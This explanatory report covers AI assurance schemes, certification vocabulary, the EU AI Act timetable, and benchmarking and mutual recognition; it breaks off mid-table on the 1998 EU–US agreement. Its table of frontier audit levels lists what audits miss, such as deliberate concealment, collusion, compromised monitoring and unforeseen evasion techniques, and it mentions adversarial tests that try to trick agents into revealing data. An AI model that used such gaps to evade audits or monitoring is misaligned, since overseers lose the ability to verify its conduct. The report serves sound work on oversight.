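# Benchmarking and mutual recognition among competing AI assurance schemes

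## How assurance schemes work and why competing ones are a problem

An assurance scheme is a set of requirements and the rules for assessing whether an organisation, product or AI system meets them. Such schemes have long covered food, electrical goods and laboratories. More recently, standards bodies, industry groups and start-ups have written them for artificial intelligence. A company that passes usually receives a certificate, which it can show to customers and regulators who cannot check for themselves.

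AI assurance schemes overlap, and few of their owners accept one another's results. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and experts for *Going pro?* and describe AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Benchmarking and mutual recognition are two ways to connect separate schemes so that one sound assessment can replace several. Both depend on who does what in an ordinary certification and who pays for it.

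### The chain from standard to certificate

The common vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard known by its number, 17000, and published by the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. It defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that something fulfils stated requirements. The object of conformity is the thing a certificate is about. It can be a product, a service, a dataset, a whole organisation or a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation runs some part of its work.

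An assurance scheme involves four parties besides the supplier being audited. The scheme owner writes and runs the scheme, and may be a government authority, a trade association or an auditing firm. The certification body audits suppliers against the scheme and issues certificates. The accreditation body checks whether certification bodies are competent and impartial, but does not audit suppliers itself. The fourth party is the buyer or regulator who relies on the certificate, often without having spoken to any of the other three.

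In a draft guide to schemes, ISO/IEC (2025) set out the steps of an assessment. The assessor plans the work, picks samples, and gathers information by testing, inspecting or auditing. Someone then reviews whether that information is adequate, decides whether the object meets the requirements, and issues a statement such as a certificate or a mark. Where the object can change over time, the scheme may add surveillance, which repeats some checks during the life of the certificate. Very detailed rules make assessments consistent, but they narrow the scheme's scope and slow its improvement. Loose rules leave the details to each assessor, and ISO/IEC warn that assessments can then differ significantly, so two certificates may differ in worth even under the same scheme.

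The organisation under assessment pays for most of this. It pays the certification body directly and can usually choose among several. Baker and Graves (2021), in *Food Safety Audits*, advise food companies to shop around for quotes and negotiate. The certification body in turn pays the accreditation body. Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, covers its costs from such fees, which it sets by the effort each assessment takes, while the government funds work that earns no fee, such as representing the country in international accreditation. Scheme owners may also charge for access to a scheme or for its use. The buyer who relies on the certificate pays none of these bills directly. Auditors thus depend financially on the organisations they audit. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2011), an earlier edition of the rules for bodies that certify management systems, lists this conflict of interest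 as a potential threat to impartiality, as does IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2016), an accreditation body's slides on the next edition.

### Four kinds of checking and three kinds of checker

People use "testing", "inspection", "audit" and "certification" loosely, especially in AI. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, testing means determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. Running a fixed list of attack prompts against a model and counting the failures would be a test. Inspection means examining an object and deciding whether it meets the requirements, using professional judgement where those requirements are general, as when an expert reads a system's technical documentation. An audit gathers information and objectively evaluates how far an object, usually a management system or a process, fulfils the requirements. ISO/IEC caution that no audit guarantees complete conformity,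 because auditors look only at samples.

Certification is a statement by an independent body that the requirements are met, and it can rest on any mixture of tests, inspections and audits. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes, who work at the German accreditation body, match these activities to the parts of an AI system. Assessors would audit the organisation, inspect or test a dataset, and inspect or test a model or validate claims about it. Certification can then cover the system as a whole. For deep neural networks, though, Kuch and Kirmes think assessors must mostly work indirectly, through the developer's management system and monitoring in use, because scientists have not settled how to measure the relevant properties of the model itself.

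Who does the checking matters as much as the method. In a first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product, and the resulting statement is called a "declaration". A second party, typically a customer auditing a supplier, has a user's interest in the product. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. Who pays for the assessment does not determine the category, and the ISO/IEC definitions explicitly distinguish these three roles from the parties to a contract. Groves and colleagues' glossary instead classes an auditor with a contract with the AI company as a second party, and only a reviewer with no contract as a third party. By that definition, most commercial certification is second-party work, so the term "third-party audit" may imply more independence in a policy paper than on a certificate.

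Regulators do not always require an outside assessor. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedures for providers of high-risk AI in the European Union. Providers of systems for education, employment and law enforcement follow an internal control procedure with no outside assessor. Providers of biometric systems must use an outside assessor unless they have fully applied the official standards, in which case they may choose the internal procedure instead.

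### One supplier, three certificates

An imaginary company sells an AI agent for answering customers' questions, and its three customers each want a different certification. A bank asks for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A hospital group asks for the AI security certification of HITRUST, an American assurance organisation. An online retailer asks for AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents launched in 2025 by a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The example is plausible because a certification body writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that customers, regulators and investors increasingly expect evidence based on recognised frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. The certification body sells such certificates, so it has an interest in the trend, but the supplier would face the same problem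 if only two customers asked.

The three certificates cover different things. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains that auditors first review the management system's design and documents, then how well it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. HITRUST says its own certification addresses whether a vendor's AI platform is secure, and points out that ISO/IEC 42001 audits typically sample evidence. HITRUST is a competitor, but the two certifications do cover different things. AIUC-1 covers the agent's behaviour. According to the audit firm Schellman, certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios, with fresh tests every quarter. The start-up behind AIUC-1 runs these technical evaluations and issues the certificate itself, while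 Schellman carries out an independent audit. The scheme owner has therefore taken over part of the certification body's job. The ISO/IEC vocabulary allows this, but it means that one company both sets the requirements and decides who meets them.

The least ambitious way to relate the three is a crosswalk, a table that maps the clauses of one standard to those of another. AIUC-1 draws on ISO/IEC 42001 among other frameworks, so the supplier could expect to fill many rows. A row on incident response would show that both schemes deal with incidents, but not whether one accepts a written plan where the other requires proof that staff have rehearsed it.

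In harmonisation, the scheme owners adopt common requirements, so all three customers ask for the same thing. Benchmarking leaves the schemes as they are. A recognition body compares each scheme with a single reference set of requirements and recognises those that meet it, and the customers then accept a certificate from any recognised scheme. Baker and Graves remind food companies that benchmarked schemes are still not all identical, and advise researching the benefits of each before choosing.

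Under mutual recognition, each party accepts the other's assessment results as if they were its own. Accreditation already works this way across borders. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) took over the work of two older international associations of accreditation bodies and launched its own recognition arrangement. UKAS describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". This helps our supplier if its auditor is in Berlin and the bank is in London. It doesn't help the supplier with the retailer, because the arrangement makes auditors' work under a given standard acceptable abroad but doesn't make ISO/IEC 42001 count as AIUC-1.

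To go further, someone has to judge equivalence, which means deciding whether different requirements achieve the same level of protection. That level is the degree of safety the accepting party requires, so in the example the hospital sets it. Suppose one scheme protects patient records with strict access controls, and another by repeatedly trying to trick the agent into revealing them. The two are equivalent for the hospital if each reduces the risk to the level it has chosen. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, a treaty on food safety and animal and plant health, uses equivalence in this sense and requires the exporting country to demonstrate that its different measures reach the importer's level. Standards writers also use the word more narrowly. Electropedia's *equivalence* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary,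 covers only different assessment results that give the same assurance about the same requirements. A claim that two AI certificates are "equivalent" can mean either, and the narrow claim is much easier to establish.

Evidence reuse is more limited than any of these agreements. An assessor accepts evidence from an earlier assessment instead of repeating a particular check, but still makes its own overall decision. ISO/IEC recommend that every scheme state whether it accepts earlier results and on what conditions.

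### Paying three times or settling for the weakest

To illustrate with invented numbers, the three assessments take the supplier's staff ten days for the bank, eight for the hospital and four for the retailer. Without recognition, the supplier spends 22 days, partly on answering the same questions about who may change the model, who is told of an incident and where customer data is stored. It also pays three auditors to collect those answers. Many overlapping audits also cause audit fatigue, a loss of attention and effort among the auditors or the people they audit.

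Suppose the three customers agree to recognise one another's certificates without first comparing the schemes. The supplier then takes only the four-day assessment, which saves it 18 days, and all three customers must accept the result, including the bank, which had asked for ten days. If longer assessments are stricter, the bank and the hospital have lost protection they deliberately chose. Longer assessments may not be stricter, since four days of attacking the agent could reveal more than ten days spent on company policies. But then the bank holds a certificate about the agent instead of the policies it wanted assessed, which is hardly better.

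The damage can spread beyond one supplier. Once all certificates count alike, a strict scheme loses clients to a lenient one, and its owner has a reason to relax it. When schemes or auditors win customers by being easier to satisfy, the resulting decline in strictness is called a race to the bottom. A benchmark is meant to prevent this. If the recognition body sets a minimum that the eight-day and ten-day schemes meet and the four-day scheme does not, the supplier needs eight days and every customer gets at least the minimum. The bank still gets less than it first asked for unless it adds its own requirements, each of which brings back some of the duplication.

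Both halves of the dilemma occur in practice. Baker and Graves recall that before food companies had common benchmarks, large customers each audited them against their own guidelines, often several times a year, which the companies found costly and strenuous. On the other side, European Accreditation (2025), the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, objects that EU product laws leave open which standard an assessment body must meet. National authorities choose differently, so the association argues that accreditations may not be comparable, that assessors' competence may suffer, and that bodies with lower costs compete unfairly with the rest. The association has an interest in harmonising its own field, and it describes a risk more than a measured decline. Still, the mechanism is the same as in the example, one level higher in the assurance chain.

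Food safety is the main precedent because both remedies have a long history there. The Global Food Safety Initiative has benchmarked private schemes since the early 2000s, and governments have judged one another's food controls under the WTO treaty since the 1990s. The comparison with AI is weak in two ways. First, food hazards are better measured. The treaty refers governments to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an intergovernmental standards body, for standards on residues and contaminants and for methods of analysis and sampling, so two laboratories can check the same claim in the same way. Kuch and Kirmes find that assessors have no agreed measure or threshold for bias in a dataset or the robustness of a model. Second, food plants change more slowly. Schemes under the food benchmark recertify a plant every year, and a processing line will often be much the same at the next visit, whereas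 an AI supplier can replace the model inside its product several times in the three-year life of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO/IEC suggest that schemes specify how far an object may change before it needs a new assessment, but this is harder to specify for a model, whose behaviour can shift with an update, than for an oven.

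## Listing the AI schemes and sorting those that can be compared

Before a recognition body can decide which schemes meet a common benchmark, it has to know which schemes exist and what their certificates cover. Names alone don't show this, because people use "AI certification" for an audit of a company's policies, a series of attacks on a chatbot and a course that an individual has passed. An inventory records the same few facts about every scheme, so the body can see which ones certify the same kind of thing.

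### What goes into the inventory

The most important entry is the object of conformity. The compiler should copy it from the scope line of a certificate, since sales pages tend to be vaguer. One name can also cover two objects. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, certifies both AI products and professionals under the name CertifAIEd, so CertifAIEd needs two rows.

Counting a scheme's requirements is not very informative, because companies may not all have to meet the same ones. *EN 18286* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a presentation by specialists at the certification body BSI, describes the data-management controls in ISO/IEC 42001 as selectable. A company chooses which controls apply to it and lists them in a statement of applicability. Two certified companies may therefore have adopted different safeguards, so a recognition body needs the statement as well as the certificate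 to know what the auditor checked.

The inventory should then give each scheme's method of assessment and its depth, meaning how much assessors rely on their own findings rather than the company's word. An auditor who only reads an incident plan has assessed it less deeply than one who also interviews the on-call engineers, though both may report "incident response: audited".

Who does the assessing also matters. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI extends its public register of cloud providers to AI. Providers assess themselves at one level and need outside certification at another, so a buyer who asks only whether a supplier "is in STAR" cannot tell which kind of assessment the supplier has had.

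An inventory should record each certificate's expiry date, which changes end the certificate early, and who has to notice those changes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks because the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails.

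The last entry is legal effect, which the compiler should take from the law itself, or at least from a regulator, and not from whoever sells the certificate. Every entry also needs a date. On 21 July 2026, Naderi and colleagues still listed EN 18286, a European standard on quality management for AI, as unpublished. By the end of that month, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible for it, had announced its publication, and in October the standard acquired legal effect. An inventory from early July would have been wrong by autumn about the only standard on the list with a special status in EU law.

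### Guidance-writers and certificate issuers

Most organisations that work on AI security do not issue certificates. Zenity (2026), which sells security products for AI agents, counted 18 AI security initiatives in August 2026. Six write frameworks and best practice for securing AI systems, and four are government or multilateral efforts. The rest build open-source tools, defend infrastructure or share information about attacks. Seven of the 18 work on agent security, but only two or three on certification and compliance.

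The seven are an initiative of the US standards agency NIST, the Chinese standards committee TC260, the software-security group OWASP, the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, the Coalition for Secure AI, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Open Secure AI Alliance. Several of the six outside China share corporate backers, but Zenity found no working group connecting them and expects incompatible standards unless that changes.

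Zenity has a commercial interest in making agent security look urgent and unsettled. The total also depends on what it chose to count. It left out Project Tapestry, an effort to train open AI models jointly, because the project aims to stop a few firms or countries from dominating AI, although its backers use the language of national security. An initiative that "addresses" agent security may only have published a paper on it. The count is a fair guide to where effort is going, but it doesn't show how many assurance schemes exist.

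A comparison with a different starting point reached a similar result, which makes the scarcity of certification more credible. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) rated ten AI governance instruments, chosen for variety. Only four scored "strong" on assurance: the AI Act's regime for high-risk systems, ISO/IEC 42001, IEEE CertifAIEd and the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer mark. NIST's widely used risk management framework scored "partial", and companies' in-house toolkits scored "none". The paper argues for a new kind of certification, so Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues too had a reason to find existing certification scarce.

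Zenity's count of seven includes guidance, so it is not a count of seven rival agent certificates. Companies may follow guidance in full, in part or not at all, and nobody passes or fails. A scheme gives other parties something to recognise only if it produces a result about a particular supplier. Guidance still matters because scheme owners build their requirements from it, and two schemes that draw on the same guidance will be easier to compare.

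Zenity's labels for progress are worth borrowing. It marks an initiative as "shipped" if it has produced something concrete, "early stage" if it has only launched, "opaque" if outsiders cannot judge its progress, and "dormant" if it has shown nothing for over a year. A recognition body can keep early-stage and dormant schemes in the inventory but has no reason to compare them.

### Eight schemes side by side

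The table below fills in most of these entries for eight schemes. Legal effect is covered separately after the table, because only EN 18286 has a special status under the EU's AI Act. The table omits ISO/IEC 42006 because it sets requirements for the certification bodies that audit AI companies against ISO/IEC 42001, not for the companies themselves.

| Scheme | Object of conformity | Method | Assessor | Result |
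|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | Audit of documents, then of practice, using samples | Certification body | Certificate for three years, with annual surveillance |
| EN 18286 | A provider's quality management system for a defined set of AI systems | Audit of the management system, with evidence for each AI system | The provider itself or an outside body | Presumption of conformity with one part of the AI Act |
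| AIUC-1 | An AI agent | Thousands of adversarial scenarios, repeated quarterly, and an audit | The scheme owner runs the tests; an outside firm audits | Certificate from the scheme owner |
| STAR for AI | A provider's controls over its AI services | Questionnaire or outside certification, depending on level | The provider or a certification body | Entry in a public register |
| HITRUST AI security certification | The security of a vendor's AI platform | Assessment of security controls | Outside assessor, with review by HITRUST | Certificate from HITRUST |
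| IEEE CertifAIEd (products) | An AI product | Assessment against ethical criteria such as transparency and bias | Assessor authorised by IEEE | Certificate |
| AI Verify (Singapore) | An AI system | Technical tests and process checks with a software toolkit | Usually the developer itself | Report without a pass mark |
| Frontier AI Assurance Levels (proposed) | One AI system at the lowest level, the company at higher ones | From a few weeks of testing to continuous verification | Independent auditors | Report that states its level of assurance |

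The eight schemes are at different stages. The frontier levels are a proposal, and only the lowest level has had early pilots. EN 18286 has had legal effect for less than two months, so there has been little time to build a record of its use. The others are in operation.

Uptake is harder to establish. Zenity counts over 50 general members of the AI Verify Foundation, including cloud providers, software firms and a bank. This shows interest in the toolkit, but a company can join without testing any system. The evidence on ISO/IEC 42001 conflicts. Papakonstantinou and colleagues rate it "none" as a signal to the market, whereas the certification body writing for the Cloud Security Alliance reported that customers increasingly expect it. Part of the difference is audience, as a bank's purchasing department may well ask for a standard that most shoppers don't know. Both sources also have something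 to promote. The number of valid certificates in a public register, with their scopes, would be better evidence than either.

### How deep an assessment goes

Two auditors can examine the same company and learn very different amounts about it. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for reporting how much an auditor has learned about frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels and borrows from financial auditing, where an auditor gives either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. The dates and costs in the table are the paper's estimates from January 2026.

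| Level | Duration | Auditors' access | What they can still miss | Feasible | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The system's inputs and outputs, with a little non-public information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's internals, company records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
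| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Collusion; compromised monitoring or hardware | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The above, plus physical inspections and several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Only levels 1 and 2 matter for now, and their typical findings differ considerably. After a level 1 audit, the auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. The auditor has taken most of the company's statements at face value. After a level 2 audit, the auditor might report that it repeated the company's own tests with the same outcome and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure for this model. That rules out sloppiness and selective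 reporting of good results, at least in the areas sampled. Neither level is likely to expose a company that sets out to deceive its auditors.

The levels differ in what they cover as well as in depth. A level 1 audit concerns a particular system and supports few conclusions about the company, whereas level 2 covers the company's practices more broadly. A buyer who files level 1 and level 2 reports on the same developer together under "independently audited" loses both distinctions. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call a level 1 engagement an audit, but they still recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, with level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers.

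The scale has weaknesses as a way to compare schemes. Its cost figures are very uncertain by the paper's own account, and the dates for levels 2 to 4 depended on investment in new methods. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies or sell certification, including the start-up behind AIUC-1, and would gain from demand for deeper audits.

The questions behind the scale are also useful beyond frontier developers. For any scheme in the inventory, one can ask whether assessors accepted the company's statements, checked a sample they chose themselves, or could look at anything without a time limit. HITRUST's remark that ISO/IEC 42001 audits typically sample evidence is a claim about this kind of depth.

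### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show compliance with the AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough to show that a provider meets this requirement.

Under the Act, European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and a system that complies with one has a presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to show that the system breaks the rules. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) adds that the legal effect comes from citation in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, rather than from the standard itself. An annex to each standard maps its requirements to provisions of the law, and independent consultants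 appointed by the Commission check the mapping.

ISO/IEC 42001 has no such citation for the AI Act. According to the Commission, the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286.

Suppose the supplier from the earlier example, which got its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to satisfy the bank, adapts its agent to screen job applicants. The Act classifies that use as high-risk, and Article 17 sets out what the supplier's quality management system must contain. Naderi and colleagues compared six elements of Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001. They found nothing in the standard for three of them: a strategy for complying with the Act, the reporting of serious incidents, and communication with authorities.

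They found a looser match for the remaining elements. ISO/IEC 42001 has requirements for design and testing, but they apply to the company's processes and not to each AI system. Its data controls are optional. It requires the company to evaluate its own performance, whereas the Act requires monitoring of each product after its sale. If the screening agent began to reject every applicant over fifty, the supplier might have a procedure for discussing the problem internally but none for reporting it to the regulator.

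Some of the work done for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can be reused for EN 18286. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between the two standards as high for leadership, planning, staff support, documentation and internal review, and as weakest for controls on individual products. The supplier can therefore keep its governance and add evidence for each system. BSI has a commercial interest in the view that customers need both standards, because it audits companies against ISO/IEC 42001 and markets services for EN 18286. The Commission, which sells neither service, agrees that the international standard is not enough.

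The presumption from EN 18286 covers only Article 17 of the Act. The standard is neither a risk management system nor a procedure for assessing a product. The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing for members of the parliament, lists EN 18286 as the only published harmonised standard and describes the rest as still in development. For the Act's other requirements, the supplier has to make its own case that the screening agent complies.

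The presumption follows from complying with the standard, so the supplier does not need to buy a certificate to get it. As Jacobs and colleagues explain, providers of employment systems, among others, assess their own compliance. Naderi and colleagues are therefore wrong about many providers and deployers when they say that anyone providing or deploying high-risk AI in the EU will need a third-party assessment. The supplier may well want an outside auditor, to reassure employers or to find its own mistakes, but the Act does not oblige it to hire one for this product.

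EN 18286 would be a poor choice for the supplier's original product, the customer-service agent, if that agent is not high-risk. The standard defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider with no such requirements has little to certify. Naderi and colleagues estimate that such a provider could apply about 47% of the clauses as written and another 37% after reinterpretation. The remaining 16% or so, which form the regulatory core, would have nothing to apply to. A customer who asks every AI supplier for EN 18286 because it sounds stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 will often be asking for the wrong standard.

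### The AI Act timetable as it stands

The standards came late, and the delay contributed to a change in the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked for them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. They adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, once the Commission had published its decision in the Official Journal.

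By then the EU had postponed the duties that the standard supports. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements among the reasons for the delay. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text.

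Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems now start later. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Under the original timetable, every rule would have applied by 2 August 2027. The supplier with the screening agent therefore has until December 2027 to comply, and more harmonised standards may be available by then.

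General-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build, fall under separate obligations. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It points developers to a code of practice, which helps them comply but gives no presumption of conformity. A frontier audit at any level therefore gives no presumption of conformity either.

### Sorting the schemes

Once the entries are filled in, a recognition body can group the schemes by object of conformity and then divide each group by depth. ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 fall into different groups because, as Naderi and colleagues describe them, they belong to the same family but have different objects. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation governs AI, while EN 18286 concerns whether particular systems conform to the law, so they can't usefully be ranked against each other.

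AIUC-1 and AI Verify both use tests to assess AI systems, so grouping schemes by what they assess keeps the two together. They differ in how deep the assessment goes. A developer can run AI Verify, Singapore's toolkit, on its own system and receive a report with no pass mark, while under AIUC-1, outsiders test and audit the agent. Another assessor could still use the toolkit's results as evidence.

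The most promising pair to compare is AIUC-1 and HITRUST's certification. Both cover AI products sold by vendors, address security, and use outside assessors. But AIUC-1 focuses on how the agent behaves under attack, while HITRUST focuses on the security of the platform. The recognition body would have to read the test plans and a few complete assessment files before it could conclude that the two schemes assess products in similar depth. The product version of CertifAIEd might also cover the same kind of product, but its ethical criteria overlap less with theirs, and it would score poorly on a security benchmark.

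Schemes should be compared for recognition of whole certificates only if they have the same object of conformity and a similar depth of assessment. Sorting this strictly leaves small groups, and a supplier may still need a certificate from each. The bank, the hospital and the retailer in the earlier example would still require more than one assessment between them. A looser rule would save more money at first, but it would also let a supplier offer a questionnaire where a customer expected an attack on the live system, or evidence that the company is well run where the customer expected evidence that the product is safe. Where objects or depths differ, an assessor can still reuse some evidence, such as the governance records that ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 both call for.

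## Choosing a form of recognition

Once a recognition body has a group of comparable schemes, it has to decide how much of the other schemes' work each scheme's users will accept. The options range from a crosswalk to a single harmonised standard. Stronger forms of recognition save more work but require more trust, and governments have more than once signed agreements that required more trust than their regulators had in one another.

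### Six forms, from weakest to strongest

A crosswalk needs almost no trust, because each party still runs its own assessment. The supplier with three customers would use one to find documents it can reuse. If the table links the bank's clause on incidents to the hospital's, the supplier can give both the same incident plan, which saves some searching and rewriting. Crosswalks do harm when a buyer takes a filled row as proof that the supplier meets the requirement.

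A party that accepts another's test results keeps its own requirements and makes its own decision, but doesn't repeat the test. It has to trust the laboratory, and both sides have to use the same test method. In an OECD working paper, *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) describe a long-running example in electrical goods. Under the IECEE-CB scheme, which had 57 participating members at the time, certification bodies in every participating country accept a test report issued by any one of them. The exporter avoids paying for a new test abroad and waiting in a queue for it. The arrangement stops working if the product on sale differs from the one tested, as a frequently updated AI model soon would.

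Most government agreements called "mutual recognition" concern certificates. Each country keeps its own rules, and a body in the exporting country assesses products against the importing country's rules. The importing country has to trust that this body knows the rules and that the exporting country's authorities chose it carefully. The manufacturer avoids a second assessment and the risk of rejection over a small difference in procedure, but still has to build the product to both sets of rules. In the example, the bank's auditor would also assess the supplier against the hospital's requirements during the same visit. This form fails if the importing regulator insists on checking the foreign assessors itself, because it could do that without the agreement and its committees. Japan designated seven foreign bodies for electrical appliances without any such agreement.

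Benchmarking reduces the number of certificates a supplier needs. It also means far fewer comparisons for the recognition body, since eight schemes make 28 pairs but need only eight comparisons with a common reference. Everyone has to trust the recognition body to set that reference well and to notice when a scheme falls below it in practice, as customers of the private food schemes do. If the reference is too low, recognition leads suppliers to choose the cheapest scheme that meets it.

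Where the parties accept each other's rules as equivalent, the supplier follows only one set. Each side then has to trust the other's requirements, assessors and enforcement, and both need some way to compare the resulting protection. Governments have judged particular food controls equivalent. For goods in general, Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two arrangements in which governments accept each other's rules: the EU's internal market and the one between Australia and New Zealand. A product that is legal to sell in either Australia or New Zealand is legal to sell in the other, unless it is on a list of exemptions that includes road vehicles, hazardous substances and some higher-risk foods. The two governments mostly assume that their safety aims match, which is reasonable after decades of close trade and joint institutions. Countries or scheme owners that know each other less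 well could let a dangerous product through if they assumed the same without comparing their aims.

A single harmonised standard makes mutual recognition much easier because nobody has to judge whether different rules are equally strict, although the parties still have to trust one another's assessors. In 2004 the EU and the United States agreed with little difficulty to accept each other's certificates for 49 types of marine equipment, because both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organisation. But a harmonised standard is hard to write, and the European standards for the AI Act missed two deadlines. Mistakes in a shared standard also affect everyone who uses it.

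This order roughly reflects how much the parties commit to, not how well anyone is protected. A crosswalk between two demanding schemes protects a hospital better than a single weak standard does.

### How accreditation bodies recognise one another

Several of these forms depend on trusting an assessor in another country. Accreditation is the usual way to supply that trust, and it works in five steps:

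1. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS, organises its work to meet ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies.
2. Evaluators from other accreditation bodies examine it. Regional groups run these peer evaluations, among them European Accreditation and the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC).
3. If the evaluation goes well, the body signs an international recognition arrangement for particular kinds of work, known as scopes.
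4. Within those scopes, it accredits certification bodies, laboratories or inspection bodies.
5. The other signatories treat results from those bodies as being as reliable as results from bodies they accredited themselves.

Until the end of 2025 there were two such arrangements. ILAC ran one, which covered testing and calibration laboratories from 2000 and inspection bodies from 2012. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the other, which covered the certification of management systems, products and people. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) succeeded both and combined their scopes (IAF, 2026). Certified companies should notice little change. IAF's members recommended in *GA Resolutions* that unfinished peer evaluations continue from the stage they had reached, and that the old rules stay in force until Global ACI writes its own. Global ACI also took over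 IAF's unfinished work on documents such as the rules on audit length and on observing auditors at work, according to its *Bangkok 2025 Approved GA02 Resolutions* (2025).

Whether the arrangement covers AI management systems depends on how it defines a scope. IAF used five levels. For information security, these are the standard for accreditation bodies, the activity of certifying management systems, the general standard for certifiers, extra requirements for certifiers of security systems, and ISO/IEC 27001, the security standard that companies must meet. If two accreditation bodies have recognition only for the first three levels, IAF describes the certificates as "equally reliable" because the certifiers meet the same standard. Recognition for all five makes the certificates "equivalent" in the narrow sense, because the companies also meet the same standard.

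IAF's table, now archived, did not list ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation bodies had therefore checked one another's oversight of management-system certifiers in general, but not of AI audits. Adding a standard need not take long. Between their assemblies in October 2024 and October 2025, IAF's members added anti-bribery management systems and recorded 24 accreditation bodies as extending their recognition to cover these systems. They also added compliance management systems and product carbon footprints, but not AI.

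The evidence from Asia and the Pacific is less clear. APAC (2026) lists AI management systems in an overview of its work as of September 2025. The overview also lists asset management and business continuity, which had no row in IAF's table either, so it goes beyond IAF's scopes. It may reflect recognition within the region or only the programmes that individual members offer. An accreditation body can start accrediting for a standard before its peers have evaluated that part of its work. A buyer who wants to rely on a foreign ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should check Global ACI's current list.

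National bodies already accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS granted its first accreditation to BSI, the British certification body, and the American accreditation body ANAB runs a programme that applies ISO/IEC 42006, the additional requirements for AI certifiers, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*. In March 2026 BSI (2026) announced that it had added ANAB's accreditation to those of UKAS and the Dutch accreditation body, and was the first certifier to hold all three. If one accreditation were accepted everywhere, the other two would be of little use. Customers may simply prefer an accreditation body they know, in which case formal recognition hasn't yet changed what they ask for.

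Accreditation also covers only the auditor's competence and impartiality, so even a wider scope would not show a buyer how strict the standard is. If an AI standard required only a written policy, an accredited auditor would only have to check that the policy existed. IAF's table included the rival private food schemes BRCGS, IFS and FSSC 22000 without comparing their requirements. The owner of a private AI scheme could also seek a place in the new arrangement, but acceptance would show that accreditation bodies can oversee the scheme's auditors, not that the scheme is hard to pass.

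Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) offers regulators and buyers a model clause that requires certificates from bodies whose accreditor has signed the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". Read strictly, that wording could have excluded every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the end of 2025, because the standard had no scope of its own.

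### Why the EU–US agreement worked in only some sectors

In 1998, after four years of negotiation, the EU and the United States agreed to accept certain assessments by each other's designated bodies, while each kept its own rules. Business leaders on both sides had lobbied hard for the agreement, and some estimates put the savings above $1.5 billion. The European Community and United States' *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) has six annexes, one for each sector, which had very different results. One annex covers electromagnetic compatibility, which means that a device doesn't disturb others or suffer from their interference.

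| Sector | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | In operation from December 2000 | A global market with many international standards |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | In operation from December 2000 | Close links with telecommunications |
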